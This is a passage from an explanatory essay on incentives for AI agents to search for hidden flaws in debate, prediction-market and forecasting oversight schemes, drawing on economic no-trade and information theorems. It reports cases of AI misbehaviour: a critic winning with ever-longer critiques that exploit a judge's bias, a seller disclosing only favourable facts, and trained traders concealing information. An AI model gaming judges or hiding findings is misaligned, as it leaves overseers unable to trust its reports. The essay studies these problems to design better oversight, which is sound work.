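# Incentives to investigate in debate, market and prediction oversight of AI

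## What are AI agents in these schemes paid for, and what does investigating cost them?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to judge unaided. Several proposals give part of the judging to other AI systems that compete with each other. These agents argue before a judge, trade on what a judge will come to believe, or try to make the better forecast. The designers count on this rivalry to expose *hidden flaws*, which are defects in an AI system's output that no one sees without deliberately searching. But searching takes effort, and economists have long known that in some situations rational agents who must pay for information decline to gather it. So it matters what each scheme rewards and what an AI agent gives up by searching.

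### Why have AI systems check one another?

The original argument for debate, in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), begins by sorting tasks according to how much a person can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others but can still judge the result, such as a simulated robot's backflip. For harder tasks, an answer's flaws may be too subtle for a human to notice, and a second system could help by pointing them out. But an alleged flaw may itself be mistaken, in which case someone has to point out the flaw in that claim, and so on. Continuing this process produces a debate.

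A more recent argument comes from software, where coding agents produce more than people can read with care. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this led OpenAI to run an AI reviewer over every code change its staff propose. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes the same problem. Code output per engineer at the company had grown 200% in a year, and reviewers only skimmed many changes. After Anthropic put a team of reviewing agents on nearly every change, the share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. In one case, the agents flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a live service's authentication. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone.

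Trębacz and colleagues think checking a code change can be easier than writing one, because writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while refuting a bad one usually takes a few well-aimed tests. Alibaba's Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that for coding agents, confirming that code does what its user intended has become harder than writing it. Both could be right about different flaws, since a crash is much easier to demonstrate than a misread intention.

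### Debate, market making and forecasting contests

In a debate, two agents argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a model. Under the rules that Irving and colleagues proposed, both agents see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the winner. The method depends on their claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer, asymmetric version, in which a single Google DeepMind model is trained to play two roles. As the generator, it solves a mathematics problem, and as the critic, it argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. If six votes favour the generator, the generator's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

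Market making, which Evan Hubinger proposed in *AI safety via market making* (2020), replaces the opponent in debate with a changing prediction. One model, the predictor, estimates the probability that the judge will end up answering yes to a question. A second model, the adversary, then makes an argument to move the judge as far as possible from that prediction. The two repeat these steps until the predictions settle. The predictor is rewarded for anticipating the judge's final belief, and the adversary is rewarded for shifting the estimate. In Hubinger's version, both rewards depend on what the judge comes to believe, not on whether it is true. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) later had several language models trade on a shared probability, and *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends the idea beyond yes-or-no questions.

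In a forecasting contest, each agent states the probability of an event, and a formula scores that probability against the outcome once it is known. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes subtracting the average score of an agent's rivals from the agent's own score. This is meant to stop forecasters from steering a decision-maker towards whichever action has the most predictable results. Under this rule, an agent gains nothing by making the world easier to predict, because its rivals' scores rise by as much as its own. To run such a contest over hidden flaws, someone must eventually establish, independently of the agents, the *ground truth* about whether a flaw was present.

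### Payoffs, beliefs and scores

Payoffs are *zero-sum* when one agent's gain is always the others' loss, as in Hudson's contest. In the debates of Kenton and colleagues, the two rewards add up to one instead of zero, but the same reasoning applies because a constant that the agents can't influence doesn't change their best choices. The agents' combined reward stays fixed whatever they do, so any effort they put in leaves them worse off as a pair.

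An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. It treats a trained model's strategy as its policy, which is how the model's weights dispose it to behave across every debate it might enter. The question is therefore whether a general habit of searching earns more on average than a general habit of not searching, and a single debate in which the search found nothing is very little evidence either way.

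Agents have a *common prior* when their beliefs differ only because they have seen different evidence. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume one for every agent in their model, as economists commonly do. This is a strong assumption because it rules out two agents who know all the same facts and still disagree about how likely a flaw is.

A *proper scoring rule* is a formula paying for forecasts under which reporting one's true belief gives the highest expected score. The simplest is the quadratic rule. Let p be the probability of a flaw that the agent reports, and let x equal 1 if there turns out to be a flaw and 0 if there does not. The score is

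S = 1 − (x − p)²

Suppose that the agent really believes the probability to be q. Its expected score is then

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The report p appears only in the last term, which is zero when p = q. An agent that believes 10% and reports 10% has an expected score of 0.91. Reporting 0% would lower that to 0.90, and reporting 30% would lower it to 0.87. The designer multiplies scores by a number K, the *reward scale*, to turn them into rewards.

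The middle term, q(1 − q), is the only reason a scoring rule rewards investigation. It shrinks as the agent's belief approaches 0 or 1, so an agent that knows more expects to score more. The term does not depend on whether the agent reports its belief honestly.

### Finding, reporting and convincing

People often describe these schemes as rewarding agents for "exposing flaws", a phrase that covers finding a flaw, reporting it honestly, and convincing the judge that it exists. An agent can do any one of these without the others, and recent work includes examples of nearly every such case.

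A critic can convince the judge without finding out whether a solution is correct. In early runs, before Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favored long answers. It didn't need to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, since it could win against both.

A critic can also find a flaw without convincing the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired five stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles, and compared debate with an arrangement in which a model defends its own answer unopposed. In three pairings, a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 percentage points on macro-F1, a standard accuracy measure, mostly because judges stopped endorsing wrong answers. In the other two, the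 critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked less once it had spoken, summarising its objection instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic must know more than the judge and that the judge must also verify what it hears. Five pairings are few, and neither condition was met in the two that failed, so the experiment cannot show how much each matters alone.

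An agent that finds information may still not report it honestly. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh imagine a seller of information who knows two facts. The first raises the buyer's estimate of the probability of some event from 10% to 40%, and the second then lowers it to 20%. If the buyer pays according to how useful the information looks when it arrives, the seller earns the most by disclosing only the first fact.

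An agent has to find a flaw before it can honestly report it, but finding has had the least attention. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs an international research fund called the Alignment Project. The fund's call for work by economists, *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025), lists the economics of debate as an open area. In it, the institute asks how an AI system with its own aims would choose what to reveal in a debate, and asks of debate protocols in general, "Under what assumptions do these protocols fail?" UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the same agenda on the fund's own site, also invites work on debaters with limited reasoning power and on collusion between AI systems set to monitor one another. Most of the economic models it recommends for the question about debate assume a sender who already has the information, which leaves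 open whether the sender would have made the effort to acquire it.

Economists have begun to respond to the invitation. Alex Smolin of the Toulouse School of Economics and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern University hold one of the fund's 60 grants for a project on misalignment, robustness and trust, according to TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026). Four Canadian projects that joined the same effort draw on fields that include game theory, according to Brooks's *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (2026).

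### What an investigation costs

The *investigation cost*, c, is what an agent gives up by investigating, measured in units of its reward. For a human auditor, this would be hours and boredom. For an AI agent, it could take several forms, and the agent doesn't always bear them itself.

The most visible cost of investigating is computation, which providers bill by the token, a fragment of a word. The documentation for Anthropic's *Code Review* puts the average review at $15 to $25, and more for large changes. Harder searches cost far more. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a price of a few thousand dollars for finding a security vulnerability worth acting on, with no guarantee that it proves severe. Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer varying amounts of computation to check code with known bugs. Even with a small fraction of the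 tokens spent on writing the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs. But as the budget shrank, recall fell faster on code that a model had written than on human code, which makes small budgets less promising for having AI systems check each other's work.

The agent's owner pays these bills. They enter c only if the training or deployment arrangement passes them on to the agent, for instance by subtracting something from its reward for each token used. Kenton and colleagues do penalise length, but only in the written critique. Their critic loses reward in proportion to the number of words by which its critique exceeds a limit of 50, 100 or 150. The critic also reasons in private before it writes, and none of the reward terms they describe penalises the length of that reasoning. Such a penalty discourages the critic from reporting a complicated flaw but does little to discourage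 it from searching for one. If c is close to zero, most of the economic worries about investigation become much weaker, so a designer who wants agents to search should first check what the reward penalises.

Even when tokens are free, a model has a limited context, the amount of text it can take into account at once, so tracing one suspicion leaves less room for tracing another. Anthropic's local review command deals with this by running the reviewer as a separate agent with its own context, so that the review does not fill up the user's conversation.

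Finally, an agent that investigates may forgo reward on other work. Suppose an agent earns reward for each task it completes before a deadline, and it could have earned 0.05 in the time a careful search takes. Then c, the cost of investigating, is at least 0.05, however little the electricity costs.

Some flaws can't be found by paying more for investigation. Buhl and colleagues discuss obfuscated arguments, which contain a mistake that neither debater can locate with any feasible amount of computation. These arguments need a different protocol, and Buhl and colleagues base their sketch on one designed to handle them.

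### Who can decline to play?

Economists usually impose a *participation condition*: an agent free to stay out must expect to do at least as well by taking part. Whether this applies to an AI agent depends on the setting. In training, the agent can't opt out. Kenton and colleagues fill each training batch with episodes in which the model plays generator and episodes in which it plays critic, and it can't decline either role. It can, however, write a plausible objection without checking anything. A training scheme therefore only needs to reward investigating more than not investigating, even if the rewards are negative on average.

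In deployment, by contrast, someone, usually the owner, can decline to pay for an investigation. Customers of Anthropic's review service choose whether reviews run once per change, after every revision or only on request, and they can set a monthly spending cap. Once spending reaches the cap, the service skips the review and posts a notice. An outside firm would make a similar choice about a forecasting contest as a whole, and wouldn't enter its agent if the expected winnings didn't cover the computing bill.

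### A running example

Suppose a coding agent submits a change, and 10% of such changes contain a hidden flaw (the *flaw rate*, π = 10%). A second agent can investigate the change at cost c. The investigation finds an existing flaw with probability d = 80% (the *detection rate*) and never reports a flaw that isn't there.

Imagine 1,000 such changes. A hundred have a flaw, and the investigator finds 80 of them and misses 20. The remaining 900 are clean. So the investigator comes back empty-handed 920 times, and in 20 of those cases a flaw is there all the same:

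P(flaw | nothing found) = π(1 − d) / (1 − πd) = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 2.2%

An unsuccessful search thus lowers the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 2.2%. The search succeeds 8% of the time, and the probability then rises to 100%.

The numbers are illustrative, and two of the assumptions are generous. Real reviewers raise false alarms. Anthropic reports that its engineers marked under 1% of findings as incorrect, which is close to the ideal, but Trębacz and colleagues still subtract the expected cost of false alarms, and the cost of a human's time to check, from the value of any finding. The detection rate is also hard to know. Their test used only bugs that people had already identified, so it cannot measure how many bugs both the reviewer and the people missed.

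Searching again brings rapidly diminishing returns. An agent that has searched and found nothing puts the probability of a flaw at 2.2%, down from 10%. If a second investigation has the same detection rate and its misses are independent of the first one's, it finds a flaw with probability 0.022 × 0.8, or about 1.7%, compared with 8% for the first, and it still costs c. A rival that has not searched still puts the probability of a flaw at 10%. The two agents started with the same prior but now disagree, so they appear to have something to bet about.

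## What do the no-trade theorems prove, and do they apply to AI agents?

Suppose the agent that has searched and found nothing offers to sell its rival, for 6 cents, a claim that pays $1 if the code change has a flaw. Before the offer, the rival values the claim at 10 cents. But an agent that had found a flaw would want to buy the claim, not sell it, so the rival can infer that the search found nothing, lower its estimate of the chance of a flaw to 2.2%, and decline. If the searcher had offered to buy, the rival would have inferred that there was a flaw and declined that offer too.

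Economists proved in the 1970s and 1980s that bets fall through in this way under quite general conditions. These no-trade theorems imply that a private finding can be worthless to someone who hopes to bet on it. If so, bettors would have no reason to spend money or effort obtaining one.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

The earliest of these results is about beliefs. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considered two people who have a common prior but have seen different evidence about an event. He proved that if their current probabilities for the event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

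To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that agent 1 puts the probability of a flaw at q₁ and agent 2 puts it at q₂. Let P be the most specific fact that is common knowledge between them. Agent 1's evidence divides the situations in which P holds into separate groups, and agent 1 must arrive at q₁ in every group, since otherwise q₁ would not be common knowledge. The probability of a flaw given P alone is an average over these groups, so it is also q₁. Agent 2's evidence divides the same situations differently, but the same reasoning shows that the probability of a flaw given P is q₂. Since both agents started from the same prior, q₁ and q₂ must be equal.

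Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is initially equally likely. Two people each toss it once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. They put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and 1/3, respectively. When they announce these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each had made an unknown number of tosses, they might have to announce revised numbers many times, because neither would know how much evidence the other had. The theorem implies that they would still eventually agree.

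### The Milgrom–Stokey theorem

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, extended the argument from beliefs to deals. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The traders are rational and do not enjoy risk for its own sake.
- Before any private evidence arrives, no gains from trade remain. Any further deal that helped one trader would hurt another.
- The traders agree on how to read evidence, meaning how likely each piece of evidence would be with a flaw and without one. A common prior guarantees this.
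- When they trade, it is common knowledge that the deal is possible and that everyone accepts it.

Under these conditions, private evidence cannot lead to a deal that any trader strictly prefers to no deal. Traders who dislike risk do not trade at all.

To see why, suppose there were such a deal, and again let R be the most specific fact that is common knowledge when the traders accept it. If R holds, each trader is willing to accept, whatever they have learned privately. Before any evidence arrived, the traders could therefore have signed a contract to carry out the deal if R held and to do nothing otherwise. Averaging over everything they might learn, each trader would have expected to do at least as well with the contract as without it, and at least one would have expected to do better. So there were still gains from trade at the start, which contradicts the second condition.

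Milgrom and Stokey also give a numerical example, which is easy to adapt to hidden flaws. Suppose that 100 code changes each produce one of five patterns in the test logs:

| Pattern | Flawed changes | Clean changes | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 20% |

Agent 1 cannot distinguish pattern 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. Agent 2 cannot distinguish pattern 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. They consider an even one-dollar bet that agent 1 wins if there is a flaw and agent 2 wins if there is not.

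Suppose the pattern is 3. Agent 1 knows only that it is 3 or 4. Of the 30 changes with those patterns, 20 are flawed, so agent 1 puts the probability of a flaw at 67% and likes the bet. Agent 2 knows only that the pattern is 2 or 3, puts the probability at 33%, and likes the bet too. Each expects to win 33 cents on average.

Thinking one step ahead does not stop them. Agent 1 can check that agent 2 would want the bet under pattern 3 and also under pattern 4, so agent 2's acceptance seems to contain no news. Agent 2 can reason in the same way. The bet only falls apart when they go further:

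1. Under pattern 1, agent 2 knows the pattern exactly and refuses, because 80% of such changes are flawed. Under pattern 5, agent 1 knows the pattern exactly and refuses, because only 20% are.
2. If agent 1 sees "1 or 2" and agent 2 accepts, the pattern must be 2, which is bad for agent 1. So agent 1 refuses. If agent 2 sees "4 or 5" and agent 1 accepts, the pattern must be 4, which is bad for agent 2. So agent 2 refuses.
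3. If agent 1 sees "3 or 4", it now knows that agent 2 would refuse under pattern 4. If agent 2 sees "2 or 3", it knows that agent 1 would refuse under pattern 2. The bet can therefore go ahead only under pattern 3, where the odds are even and neither agent expects to gain.

At this point any dislike of risk or any fee, however small, is enough to stop the bet. The economist Milton Harris named the result the Groucho Marx theorem, after Groucho's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

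### From no trade to no investigation

Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, reached a similar conclusion by adding up the traders' winnings. He considered a purely speculative market, in which the winnings sum to zero and nobody is trading to insure against a risk they already carry. Let Gᵢ be trader i's winnings. Traders may stay out, so the participation condition applies:

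E[Gᵢ | what i knows] ≥ 0

If one trader expected to win, the others would have to lose on average, and anyone who expected to lose would have stayed out. So every trader's expected winnings are zero.

Tirole gives an example that closely resembles the case of a hidden flaw. A seminar speaker states a proposition and offers to bet on it. Members of the audience either know nothing about it or have a counterexample. Those who know nothing won't bet against someone who has worked on the topic. The speaker realises that only people with a counterexample would accept, and withdraws the offer. Tirole also shows that being able to resell a claim later makes no difference, provided all the traders plan rationally over the whole life of the market.

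None of these models includes a cost of investigating, but we can add a cost c and treat whether an agent has investigated as part of its private information. By Tirole's argument, an agent that has investigated expects to gain nothing from betting, so its expected payoff is −c. An agent that neither investigates nor bets gets zero. In equilibrium, then, nobody investigates, however small c is. This holds even if agents investigate secretly, because in equilibrium rivals know how often other agents investigate, even if they cannot see when. Milgrom and Stokey end by asking, "Why do traders bother to gather information if they cannot profit from it?"

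### Do AI agents have a common prior?

No published work appears to apply these theorems to debates or markets that oversee AI, so what follows is argued from the theorems' conditions, not proved. *Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) comes closest, but it uses "trade" to mean a failure to reach equilibrium. Its agents have no private evidence. Each commits to a repeating sequence of moves, whose length represents its computing power. If two agents' sequences have the same length, either agent could do better by lining up a winning reply to each of the other's moves, so in some games they never reach equilibrium. If the lengths differ slightly, the sequences drift out of step and neither agent can exploit the other. This is a reason to doubt that identical agents always reach equilibrium, but it doesn't show whether an agent would pay for a finding.

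A common prior is a more realistic assumption for some AI agents than for people. Aumann discusses the economist John Harsanyi's view that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. No two people have ever been in that position, but two copies of one model nearly are, since they have the same weights and training data. Different instructions, or separate training for the two sides of a debate, could still give them different priors. Models from different companies have less in common, and a model and a human judge have even less.

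*Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024) proves a converse to the no-trade result. If agents have no common prior, there is some bet they would all accept, though it need not be about the flaw in question. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) shows that for assets it calls threshold verifiable, traders' valuations cannot be common knowledge and still differ, whatever the traders' priors. For every other asset, some set of priors makes this possible.

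Small differences in priors don't help much, though. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) considers Aumann's theorem in connection with committees that oversee a powerful AI system, and cites a result by Ziv Hellman that limits how far agents with similar priors can end up disagreeing. A similar limit applies to bets. Suppose one agent thinks that 10% of changes have flaws and another thinks 12%, and they agree about everything else. Their probabilities differ by 2 percentage points, and a bet on a $1 claim can range at most from losing $1 to winning $1, a difference of $2. So their expected winnings, each by its own estimate, add up to at most 4 cents. If investigating costs more than that per claim, betting still can't pay for it. Larger stakes would raise the limit in proportion.

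Milgrom and Stokey's theorem can hold even when agents disagree widely about the flaw rate. If the agents have already made all the bets that this disagreement justifies, new evidence gives them no reason to make more, as long as they agree on how to interpret it. Disagreement may still motivate effort in a debate, where the agents have not chosen their stakes.

### Can AI agents see through one another's offers?

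The theorems also require agents to draw the right conclusions from an offer, and critics have long doubted that people do this. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), an economics blog post, argues that the Milgrom-Stokey theorem assumes every trader can already calculate the equilibrium price, and so leaves out how prices form.

Experiments with language models suggest that this objection has some force for AI agents too. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) had teams of three models trade on a yes-or-no question. All three were given the same prior, and their private signals together determined the answer. Eight of the twelve teams consisted of three copies of one model. In the two easiest versions, the median market's final probability for the right answer was close to 1. In a harder version it was 0.73, and in the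 hardest, which requires more than two levels of reasoning about what others know, it was 0.50, no better than chance.

In April 2026 Galanis ran more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest, where they tended to hedge near 0.5 instead of being confidently wrong. Working out why to refuse the bet on the five log patterns takes three steps of reasoning, so models like these might well accept it, though newer ones may get further.

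An agent with a private finding can profit from rivals who miss these inferences. In Galanis's markets, more capable models earned more, but models earned less when their group was more capable. An incentive that depends on naive rivals would therefore tend to shrink as the rivals improved, so it is a poor basis for overseeing more capable systems.

Agents might also update their beliefs in a non-standard way. In an example from *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025), two traders have the same holdings and attitude to risk but react differently to the same public information. Afterwards, both prefer a speculative swap to keeping what they have. Standard updating from a common prior rules out such a trade.

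### How much does agreement cost?

Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) suggests that agents need not talk for very long to reach agreement, which weakens one reason for thinking the theorems don't matter in practice. Two agents with a common prior can agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however much they each know. Agreeing to within 10 percentage points nine times out of ten would take on the order of a thousand messages.

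Work that extends Aumann's theorem to AI alignment gives a much worse bound. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) models alignment as a group of humans and AI agents, without a common prior, trying to agree on how to value outcomes. An earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), gives a bound for two agents and one task on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of states the task could be in. A task with 30 independent yes-or-no features has over a billion states.

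The bound is even worse for agents with limited computing power, because the time in Nayebi's bound grows exponentially with D. Even for two agents that have a common prior and accept very loose agreement, the estimated number of steps has about 19 trillion digits. That estimate is an upper bound for one protocol, in which the agents must pass for ideal reasoners, so it does not show that agreement must take that many steps. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), by Collina and colleagues, gives methods that run in practical time and require no assumptions about how the data arise.

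Nayebi treats debate as a special case of this framework, in which two agents must agree exactly. But debaters compete for a verdict and need not agree. The Milgrom–Stokey theorem requires common knowledge that both agents accept the deal, but they need not exchange all their beliefs. A public offer and a public acceptance can create that common knowledge in two messages, so the theorem may still apply even if full agreement is very hard to reach. The difficulty of working out what an offer implies, which Galanis found, is a more serious limit on the theorem.

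### What if an agent cannot refuse, or someone else pays?

Tirole's proof depends on every trader being free to decline. In training, agents usually are not, and this can reverse the conclusion. Return to the running example, and suppose that the training scheme sets the price of the $1 claim at 10 cents and makes the rival take the other side of whatever bet the investigator chooses. The investigator finds a flaw 8% of the time. It then buys a claim worth $1 for 10 cents and gains 90 cents. The other 92% of the time it sells for 10 cents a claim worth about 2.2 cents, and gains about 7.8 cents. Its expected winnings are

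0.08 × 0.90 + 0.92 × 0.078 ≈ 0.144

or 14.4 cents per claim. Investigating pays if it costs less than that. The rival loses 14.4 cents, so the bet is still zero-sum. Zero-sum payoffs therefore don't remove the incentive to investigate unless agents can also refuse to bet.

An agent that can't leave may still be able to decline the bet in effect. A debater can do this by adopting its opponent's answer, if that guarantees a draw, and a forecaster can do it by waiting to copy its rival's number, if the rules allow. A designer who relies on compulsory participation should look for such moves and prevent them, for example by making forecasters submit at the same time.

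The theorem also doesn't apply when money comes in from outside, because the traders' winnings no longer sum to zero. In Galanis's markets, this money comes from an automated market maker, which trades with anyone at a price set by a formula. Its losses subsidise the traders and can reach about £69 per market when the starting price is 0.5. In theory, if the questions are suitably designed, the price will come to reflect all the traders' private signals in every equilibrium. But Galanis gave the models their signals for free, so the experiment does not show whether they would have paid for them. The subsidy needed to motivate an investigation depends on what the investigation costs.

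Other traders can provide the money instead. Tirole's exceptions include people who enjoy risk, people who buy or sell regardless of the price, and people who want insurance. A company that depends on some software might buy claims that pay out if the software has a flaw, even at a poor price. The money it expects to lose on those claims could fund someone else's investigation. Even then, the investigator's rivals may learn of a finding from the price and profit from it without paying for the investigation.

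### Which oversight schemes do the theorems reach?

The theorems are a serious problem for schemes in which capable agents with similar priors bet voluntarily, and only against one another. One example is a market where companies' AI agents stake their own funds on whether released code has flaws. Another is Hudson's forecasting contest, which scores each agent relative to its rivals, if companies could choose whether to enter. In both cases, the participants' expected winnings would add up to zero before costs. If any of them spent money investigating, they would lose money as a group, and at least one would do better by staying out.

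The theorems do not apply to the same contest if a developer uses it in training and requires every agent to forecast. They also do not apply to the debate training of Kenton and colleagues, where the critic cannot decline its role, or to Hubinger's market making, where the trainer sets the rewards of both the predictor and the adversary and neither has to consent to a bet. Nor do they apply to a market whose sponsor covers the market maker's losses, even if taking part is voluntary. But agents in these schemes will not necessarily investigate. In the compulsory bet above, an agent that would have to give up 15 cents to check a single claim would still do better not to check it.

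## Why pay for a finding that others will see for free?

Outside money can keep a market open, but it doesn't keep a finding private. When an agent discovers a flaw and buys claims that pay out on it, its purchases push up the price, and every other trader can infer the finding from the price without searching. If prices fully revealed findings in this way, the agent that paid for the search would end up worse off than the others by exactly c, the cost of the search.

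### The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, turned this worry into a model. A risky asset pays

u = θ + ε

Any trader can learn θ by paying c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. In a market on hidden flaws, θ would be what an investigation finds and ε what it misses. The traders start out identical, with the same risk aversion, a. A share λ of them pay to learn θ. The rest see only the price, but they know from long experience how prices relate to payoffs. The supply of the asset also varies at random, which adds *noise* to the price. Traders who haven't paid can't observe the supply, so they can't tell whether a high price reflects good news or just a small supply.

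If all these quantities are normally distributed, seeing the price amounts to seeing

w = θ − (aσ²/λ)(x − x̄)

where σ² is the variance of ε, x is the supply and x̄ is its average. The second term hides θ, and it shrinks as more traders pay.

The share λ settles where paying and not paying give the same expected utility. If payers did better, more traders would pay, the price would reveal more, and the advantage would shrink. Leaving out interest, the condition is

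Var(u | price) / Var(u | θ) = e^(2ac)

The left side is the variance left for someone who knows only the price, divided by the variance left for someone who has investigated. If ac = 0.1, the ratio is about 1.22, so no more traders choose to investigate once knowing only the price leaves about 22% more variance than investigating would. The price has to stay somewhat uninformative, or nobody would recover the cost of investigating.

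This condition does not depend on the amount of noise. More noise leads more traders to pay, which leaves the price exactly as informative as before.

If c is low enough for a lone investigator to profit, the model has no equilibrium without noise. If some traders pay, the price reveals θ exactly, so each of them could stop paying and still learn θ from the price. If nobody pays, the price reveals nothing about θ, and a trader gains by paying. Grossman and Stiglitz also show that trade falls toward zero as noise does, so a market with any running costs would close before noise reached zero.

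This differs from the no-trade results, under which an equilibrium without investigation can last because an investigator finds nobody to bet with. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, anyone can buy or sell at the going price, and each trader is too small to affect how much the price reveals. The second assumption is reasonable for a crowd but not for a market of three agents, where the only investigator knows that if it stops searching, the price will reveal nothing.

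### What could serve as noise among AI agents?

In human markets, some people sell shares to pay for a house or buy them because a pension contribution has arrived. Economists call these people noise traders, and Dow and Gorton (2006), in *Noise Traders*, describe them as agents whose existence theorists hypothesised. AI models that all read the same transcript and trade only on whether an output has a flaw have no such reasons to trade. When one of them suddenly buys, the obvious explanation is that it has found something.

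The models' own mistakes could provide some cover for an investigator. But in a simulated market described in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the gap between the price and the asset's true value shrank steadily as language models replaced noise traders, for all three model families tested. The experiment did not test whether anyone would pay to learn the true value, but by Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning, replacing the noise traders would also remove some of an investigator's cover. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites a related stock-market study in which GPT-4 could predict returns from company news, but the predictability declined as more investors adopted language models.

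Errors that all the agents share don't hide an investigator's trades as well as random noise does. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents running the same model may make the same mistakes, so a market that works well with random traders may not work well with them. If every copy misreads the transcript in the same way, an investigator can profit by correcting the price, but its order will stand out because no other copy would have placed it.

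Agents may also learn to hide what they know. The same survey describes simulated traders, trained by reinforcement learning, that traded less on their information than they could have. This kept their profits high without any agreement between them, and made prices less informative. Such behavior would protect the reward for investigating, but an overseer who relies on the price to learn about flaws would learn less.

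A sponsor could also add noise by placing random orders. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, these orders would attract more investigators without making the price less informative, as long as some agents were not yet investigating. The sponsor would lose money on the orders, so they are a form of subsidy.

### Knowing early and uncovering what is hidden

Prices reveal findings to people who did not search for them, which makes the reward for searching too small. Hirshleifer (1971) showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* that the reward can also be too large. He distinguished *foreknowledge*, or knowing early what everyone will eventually see, from *discovery*, or recognising something that would stay hidden unless someone looked.

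Hirshleifer's example of foreknowledge is an economy whose only good is corn. The next harvest may be good or bad, and everyone has the same beliefs and the same claims to corn. Someone who learns privately how the harvest will turn out can sell the claims that are about to become worthless. In his example, this raises that person's expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, or to 10.88 if they speculate with everything they own before the news spreads. If everyone learns the news together, prices change but nobody eats any differently, and expected utility remains 9.54. Each person would pay to get the forecast privately, yet it is worth nothing to the community. When people can change what they produce, public news becomes useful, but Hirshleifer finds that private news is still worth far more to the person who has it.

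Hidden flaws can be of either kind. Suppose one coding error will crash the program for its first user next week, while another opens a back door that nobody would ever notice. A claim that pays $1 if there is a flaw pays the same for either, so an agent looks for whichever is easier to find, even if finding the crash a week early does little good. The back door may earn the agent even less, because the claim pays only if someone can demonstrate the flaw before the market settles. Chen and colleagues draw the same contrast for AI traders, and report that no current market mechanism aligns private profit with social value.

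Hirshleifer argued that inventors can profit by speculating on the effects of their inventions. Eli Whitney earned little from his patent on the cotton gin, but he could have traded on what it would do to the price of cotton and of the land that grew it. The traditional view was that discovery always pays too little, because an inventor usually captures only part of an invention's benefit. Hirshleifer left open whether the profits from speculation are too large or too small. Someone who finds a serious flaw in a company's software could similarly bet against the company, and would then have a reason to publicise the flaw, which is useful to an overseer.

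Disagreement can also make people spend too much on finding out who is right. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run and is worth $5 to society. An owner who expects to win $90 would not pay for it alone, but several owners who each think their own horse is fastest might share the cost. AI agents with very different priors could likewise overspend on an investigation.

### When several checkers share the benefit

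Many oversight arrangements have no market. For example, five companies may depend on the same software library, or a developer may reward all five reviewing agents whenever one of them catches a flaw. Each company or agent receives a benefit B from a catch, whoever makes it, so it can free-ride by leaving the checking to the others.

Diekmann (1985) analysed this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, no choice is best regardless of what the others do. An agent should check if nobody else will, and otherwise should not. *Coopshift* (2026) sets out a three-player version and notes that if each player makes a definite choice, the equilibria have exactly one volunteer. But the game does not determine which player volunteers. If the agents are identical and cannot communicate, the natural equilibrium is for each to check with the same probability, v.

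Suppose there are n agents and that a check always finds an existing flaw. An agent that checks expects πB − c. One that doesn't check gets the benefit only if a flaw exists and at least one of the other n − 1 agents checks, so it expects πB[1 − (1 − v)ⁿ⁻¹]. For agents to randomise, these two amounts must be equal, which gives

(1 − v)ⁿ⁻¹ = c/πB

The probability that nobody checks is (1 − v)ⁿ, so

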